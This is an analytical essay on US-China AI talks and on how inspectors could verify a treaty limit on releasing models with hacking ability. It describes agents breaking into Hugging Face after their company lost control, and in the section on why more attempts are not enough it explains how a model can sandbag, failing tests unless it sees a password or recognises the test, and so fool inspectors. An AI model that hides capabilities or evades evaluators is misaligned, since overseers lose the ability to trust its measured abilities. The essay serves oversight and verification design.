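At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ, he did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would begin. He was also under pressure at home over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

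These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but accepts a bargain between two leaders. On that reading, Belfield's agency is close to what Trump most dislikes, because it would judge whether American rules were adequate. A bilateral deal might be easier to reach and would cover the two countries with the most computing power. It would also leave other countries with rules they had no part in writing, even Britain, which tests models as thoroughly as anyone.

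Competition limits how far a bilateral deal could go. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He also said the Commerce Department's remote-access rule, released three days before the Shenzhen meeting, would restrict China's use of advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should hold back its best open-weight models while the United States tries to keep it from building better ones.

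### The talks as confidence-building measures

Diplomats use the term *confidence-building measures* for steps that reduce the chance of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either may have. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which began in 1963 as a teleprinter link. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed five years later. This sequence suggests that a modest agreement on communication need not take the place of a larger one, though it doesn't prove that the hotline led to the treaty.

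The AI channel could be valuable if an AI system caused damage across a border. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Shanghai bank instead, Chinese officials might have suspected American intelligence. American officials could have used the channel to explain quickly that a company had lost control of its agents and to tell the bank's engineers how to shut them out. Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe the message, which is easier if they already know the people sending it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

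For the channel to work, officials need to know whom to contact, what counts as an incident, what they must share and how soon. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to write a convention on nuclear accidents. It lists the information a country must provide, including the time, place and nature of the accident. A similar list for AI might include the affected systems, whether the agents were still running and how to recognise their traffic. The two governments could write one without settling their larger disputes, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the delay since September.

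An exchange of testing methods could do more for capability controls in the long run. If American and Chinese testers used the same simulated network, computing budget and scoring rules, they could compare results without giving each other their models. Each government would know what the other meant by a model that can attack a business network unaided. A Chinese regulator who repeated the British and American tests on K3 might also trust those results more than a foreign report published four days before release.

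Test methods can be sensitive. A good test of hacking ability may include working exploits, and one of biological knowledge may reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Each side would probably begin by sharing general methods, such as how many attempts to allow, and keep its most dangerous questions secret. Developers could also train their models to do badly on a test they had seen. Exchanging test methods is therefore better for establishing common terms than for catching a country that wants to cheat.

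Channels like this one are also easy to suspend. The United States and China signed an agreement in 1998 to hold regular talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the meetings stopped for 20 months, until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a similar break in the AI talks could last three to five times as long as that lag.

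Recent military talks suggest that the relationship has improved. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But progress on the memorandum promised in September had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed about it. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days.

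The obvious next step would be for the two countries to promise to warn each other before a company publishes the weights of a model that scores above an agreed level. This would restrict them less than a ban, since neither would have to stop the release, and it would not require an international regulator. It would also give defenders in both countries more time than the eleven days they had with K3. But neither government would want to rely on the promise without a way to check whether the other had kept it.

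## Checking a capability limit in another country

Suppose two rival states promise not to release any AI model above a set level of hacking ability, or let anyone else obtain one. Each may still build such a model and keep it. They agree that a model is over the limit if, with its safeguards switched off, it completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 10% of attempts. Defining this limit would be as hard as defining the thresholds developers use, but assume the negotiators have managed it. Inspectors then have to check that every model is under the limit before its release, and that models over the limit stay where they are.

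### What each state would declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into checking what a state has declared and checking that it has left nothing out. The declarations under the imagined agreement might look like this.

| What the state declares | What inspectors check | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
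| Every capable model that its companies plan to release, some weeks beforehand | The model's score on the agreed test | Leave a model off the list |
| The exact version, identified by a digital fingerprint | Whether the released version has the same fingerprint | Submit a weaker version for testing |
| Later changes, such as extra training or new tools | The changed model's score | Improve the model after it passes and say nothing |
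| Where it keeps models over the limit, and who can open the files | Access records and security | Secretly give a copy to an ally or a hacking group |

The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short string of characters computed from the model's file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. If a company publishes its weights, anyone can compute the hash and check whether inspectors tested the same file. This check can expose a substitution only after the model has been released.

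Customers of a closed model never see its file, so a company could submit one version for testing and sell another. Developers already do something similar without meaning to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often modify a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it.

A model can improve after it is checked, which is a problem even when the state is honest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Once a company publishes a model, people outside the company make many of the changes, and the government can't declare the ones it doesn't know about.

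Negotiators could leave a margin for improvements made to a model after testing. If those improvements might multiply its odds of success by ten, the model would have to succeed in no more than about 1.1% of attempts when tested to keep its success rate within 10% afterwards.

A secret transfer leaves the least evidence. The state was allowed to have the model, the copy fits on a few hard drives, and the original is still in its declared location when inspectors arrive. Testing the model does not reveal whether it was copied.

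### What a run of failures proves

Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the lack of any such measurement for AI.

The closest substitute is to have the model attempt the task. A success in a sound test proves that the model has the capability, but a failure doesn't prove that the capability is missing. If a model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the limit is a 10% success rate, a model at the limit has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of failing ten times in a row and being cleared.

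The same formula gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a run of failures. After ten failures, setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.26, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 26%.

| True success rate | Chance of ten failures in a row | Failures in a row needed to rule the rate out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
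| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Leaving a margin for later improvement makes the test longer. Ruling out a success rate of 1.1% takes about 270 failed attempts, compared with 29 for a rate of 10%. The British testers estimated that one long simulated attack with a Claude Opus model costs $85, so 270 attempts would cost about $23,000, which governments can easily afford.

However, requiring a model to fail every attempt would be unfair to an honest state. A model with a true success rate of 5% is within the limit, but it has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts. Inspectors would need about 300 attempts, and an agreed number of permitted successes, to tell a 5% model from a 10% model with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts, for example, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

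### Why more attempts are not enough

These calculations assume that the testers are getting the best out of the model. If their prompts are poor or their computing budget is too small, 299 failures measure only how the model performs under those conditions. Developers usually want testers to draw out a model's full abilities, because this helps them learn about dangers before release. Under this agreement, a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to want the inspectors to fail at this. The developer also knows more than the inspectors about how to get good results from the model.

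A model may also behave differently during testing. Its developer could have trained it to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a password, or the model might recognise the test by itself. Scher writes that the field lacks evaluation methods that remain reliable as models get better at recognising tests, and cites April 2026 reports by Anthropic and Meta on their own new models.

Suppose a model can complete the attack half the time, but recognises 95% of tests and fails every one it recognises. Its measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. Inspectors would then have a 48% chance of seeing 29 failures in a row and clearing the model, even though its real success rate is five times the limit. If the model recognises every test, inspectors will clear it however many attempts they make.

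Inspectors can try to bring out a hidden ability by making the simulation more realistic or by training the model further on successful attacks. Both precautions are sensible, but neither is guaranteed to work. Scher and Thiergart list proof that a model's abilities have been sufficiently elicited as something an agreement might need, and say such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work adds that capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It suggests that an agreement to slow development might let evaluators catch up, but a limit on release alone would not.

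The agreement could instead require a step that inspectors can confirm. For example, testers from both states might have to spend a month attacking the model before its release, with full access and an agreed budget. Both states would know whether this testing had happened. If the testers found no violation, the states would know that skilled people with a strong reason to find one had failed, though the model could still be over the limit.

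### Testing a model without seeing its weights

A developer will not want to give a rival state full access to its model, because the weights are its most valuable property. If the model turned out to be over the limit, the inspecting state would also have obtained the kind of file that the agreement is supposed to keep from spreading. Inspectors, in turn, need to keep their questions secret, since the test loses its value if the developer sees them.

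Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes one approach, called an *information barrier*. The equipment takes sensitive measurements but keeps them inside a protected system, so that the inspector learns little more than whether the object is genuine.

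An inspector can test a developer's model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The developer loads the encrypted model and the inspector loads the encrypted test. The hardware runs the test on the model and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of both. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and used it to run three standard benchmarks on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

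The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a similar model on an ordinary graphics chip. At the prototype's speed, one attempt at a simulated network attack would take about 20 months if it used 100 million tokens, the maximum the British and American testers allowed Kimi K3. The prototype was slow mainly because it ran on general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable graphics chips might be only about five times slower than normal.

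Speed is probably an easier problem than trust. Everyone has to trust the company that made the hardware, which would be hard for China if the company is American. Scher and Thiergart gave a medium feasibility rating to proving that the deployed model is the one that was tested, and estimated that it would take one to four years from 2024. At the time, Nvidia's secure mode worked only on a single chip, while the largest models need dozens. It was also not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because the state under inspection may control the building where the chips are kept.

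A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. It convinces someone that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the developer first sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the questions only after receiving this commitment. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score, so it can't swap in a weaker model after seeing the test.

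Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes 131 seconds. They measured the components separately, using artificial inputs. Proving 100 million tokens in pieces of that size would take one processor nearly ten months, and this is optimistic because a long attack requires the model to keep track of much more text at once. Many processors could share the work, but the leading models are far larger than this one.

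*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method prepares a proof in milliseconds, but the proof is larger and discloses some of the model's weights.

A low-technology alternative is to send inspectors to watch the developer run the test, or to run it in a data centre that both states trust. This could start soon and would let inspectors try new prompts and extra training during the test, but it would also let them see more than the developer might like. Whichever method the states choose, it can prove only that a particular model gave particular answers. Even running the test inside a sealed computer would not stop a model from hiding its ability.

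Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The proposal concerns private auditors and companies, so an agreement between rival states would presumably be even harder to check.

### Employees, records and intelligence

Evidence from people can reveal what no test of a declared model would, such as a second model or a secret copy. Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance with a ban on research that would advance frontier AI. He divides them into four groups and ranks the methods within each group by priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Several of the methods would also suit a limit on release.

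| Mechanism | Scher's ranking | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 1st of 8 for finding covert projects | Well established and easy to set up |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | 4th of 8 for finding covert projects | Easy to set up |
| Signed declarations from several employees | 6th of 12 for monitoring declared organisations | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary |
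| Records that inspectors can request | 10th of 12 for monitoring declared organisations | Easier to accept than resident auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Evaluations of models | 11th of 12 for monitoring declared organisations | Can show a need to investigate, but not settle the matter |
| Review of training on monitored chips | 1st of 5 for checking how chips are used | Especially valuable, but chip checks need more research |
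| Securing algorithms and data | 3rd of 3 for nonproliferation | Delays covert projects at first, but gives no continuing assurance |

Evaluations rank low partly because Scher's hypothetical treaty bans research, and a test shows only the results of research. They would matter more under a limit on release, where a model's legality depends on its test score. But his doubts about them would still apply, because he thinks it is currently infeasible to put an upper bound on what a model can do.

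Whistleblowing, the top-ranked mechanism, has a good precedent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff. The treaty also lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but no member has ever done so. A right to inspect may therefore go unused if governments think using it would be too provocative.

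Whistleblowing works better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 64% if 50 people know, but only 10% if five do. Training a secret frontier model probably takes hundreds of people, while copying a weights file takes a handful. Those few would also be the people the state trusted most. Intelligence agencies might detect the transfer later, for instance if a group with no AI laboratory suddenly became much better at hacking, but by then the group would already have the file.

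### How better assurance exposes more secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering the United States three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit suspicious sites, but every visit was also a chance to spy. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

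Daley thinks AI agreements are prone to a vicious circle. A state that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because AI tools that can detect a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers.

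Checking a capability limit is hardest where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is more like the fermenter, since the same chips may run a chatbot and an intelligence agency's programs on the same day.

Daley's main example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but his argument also applies to tests of capability. A rival could use a model's exact hacking score to judge how good the state's tools are. Reporting only whether the model passed reveals less, as long as inspectors can't keep changing the pass mark. If they could, seven pass-or-fail results at well-chosen pass marks would be enough to narrow the score to one of 128 equal ranges. The agreement would therefore have to set a fixed pass mark and restrict repeat tests.

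He proposes a design rule called *filterability*. The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely only on their promise to ignore what they learn by accident. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work for AI data centres against a determined state.

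Daley's argument is less persuasive for a model whose weights a company will publish within weeks, because early access does the developer little harm if the model passes. A model that fails is a harder case, which is a good reason to run the test on the developer's premises or in a sealed computer. Open-weight releases may therefore be a sensible place to start, but Daley's argument would apply in full to closed models and secret military ones.

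Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real technical doubts. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but a cheat would have had to build the cavity, contain the explosion and hide all other signs of it. Password-protected hacking skills are also a real possibility, and opponents of an AI agreement could treat them as proof that no agreement can be verified. Daley suggests that experts from both sides test such tricks together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

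### Why many designs return to chips

A test shows what a model can do, but not whether customers use that same model or whether the state has others. Hardware can help answer both questions. If the chips in a data centre sign a record of the code and weights they run, inspectors can compare the hash in that record with the hash of the model they tested. A mismatch would reveal that the company had shown them a weaker version or had changed the model later. Inspectors would still need the test, because the record does not show whether the model can break into a network.

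Chips also help inspectors look for undeclared models. The United Nations briefing paper *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. Inspectors can compare the total work a data centre has declared with what its chips could have done. They can also rerun small parts of a declared training run to check that the results match.

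Small gaps in these accounts matter. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3×10²⁶ operations in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of those operations, the remaining 5% is enough for about 60 training runs of 10²³ operations each. Honest accounts may also differ from the number of operations the chips perform. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that counts as 10²⁵ operations but requires the chips to perform 1.5×10²⁵, because they repeat some calculations to save memory.

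Much of this hardware doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A meter built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Ansari argues that such devices need to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but don't have to make it impossible.

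*Part III* of a series by Aarne and Petrie (2025) describes a more ambitious device, a separate processor in a sealed case that monitors each AI chip and can restrict what it does. To catch sabotage in the factory, inspectors would take apart one device in every thousand. If a state had secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. This sampling would help against a state that needs thousands of altered devices to train a forbidden model. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model from the system may require only one altered device, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking.

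Hardware checks are better at detecting large training runs than at preventing secret transfers or small improvements. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Someone who used one to improve a published model would probably go unnoticed.

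The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the more basic objection that it is a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over what goes into it, including chips, talent and energy. This is a serious problem for any plan to cap a country's overall AI power. A limit on releasing models with one dangerous ability would restrict countries less, since each could keep building whatever it liked.

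Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence so that a cheating state has to defeat all of them: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could begin with little preparation, but a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that a state may obey a technical rule without removing the danger behind it. For example, a model could pass an honestly run test on a simulated company network and still be good at attacking power stations.

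The order of the checks matters as much as their number. Daley warns that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model. Under a limit on release, the state would have to submit the hash and the model long enough before publication for inspectors to test the model and object.
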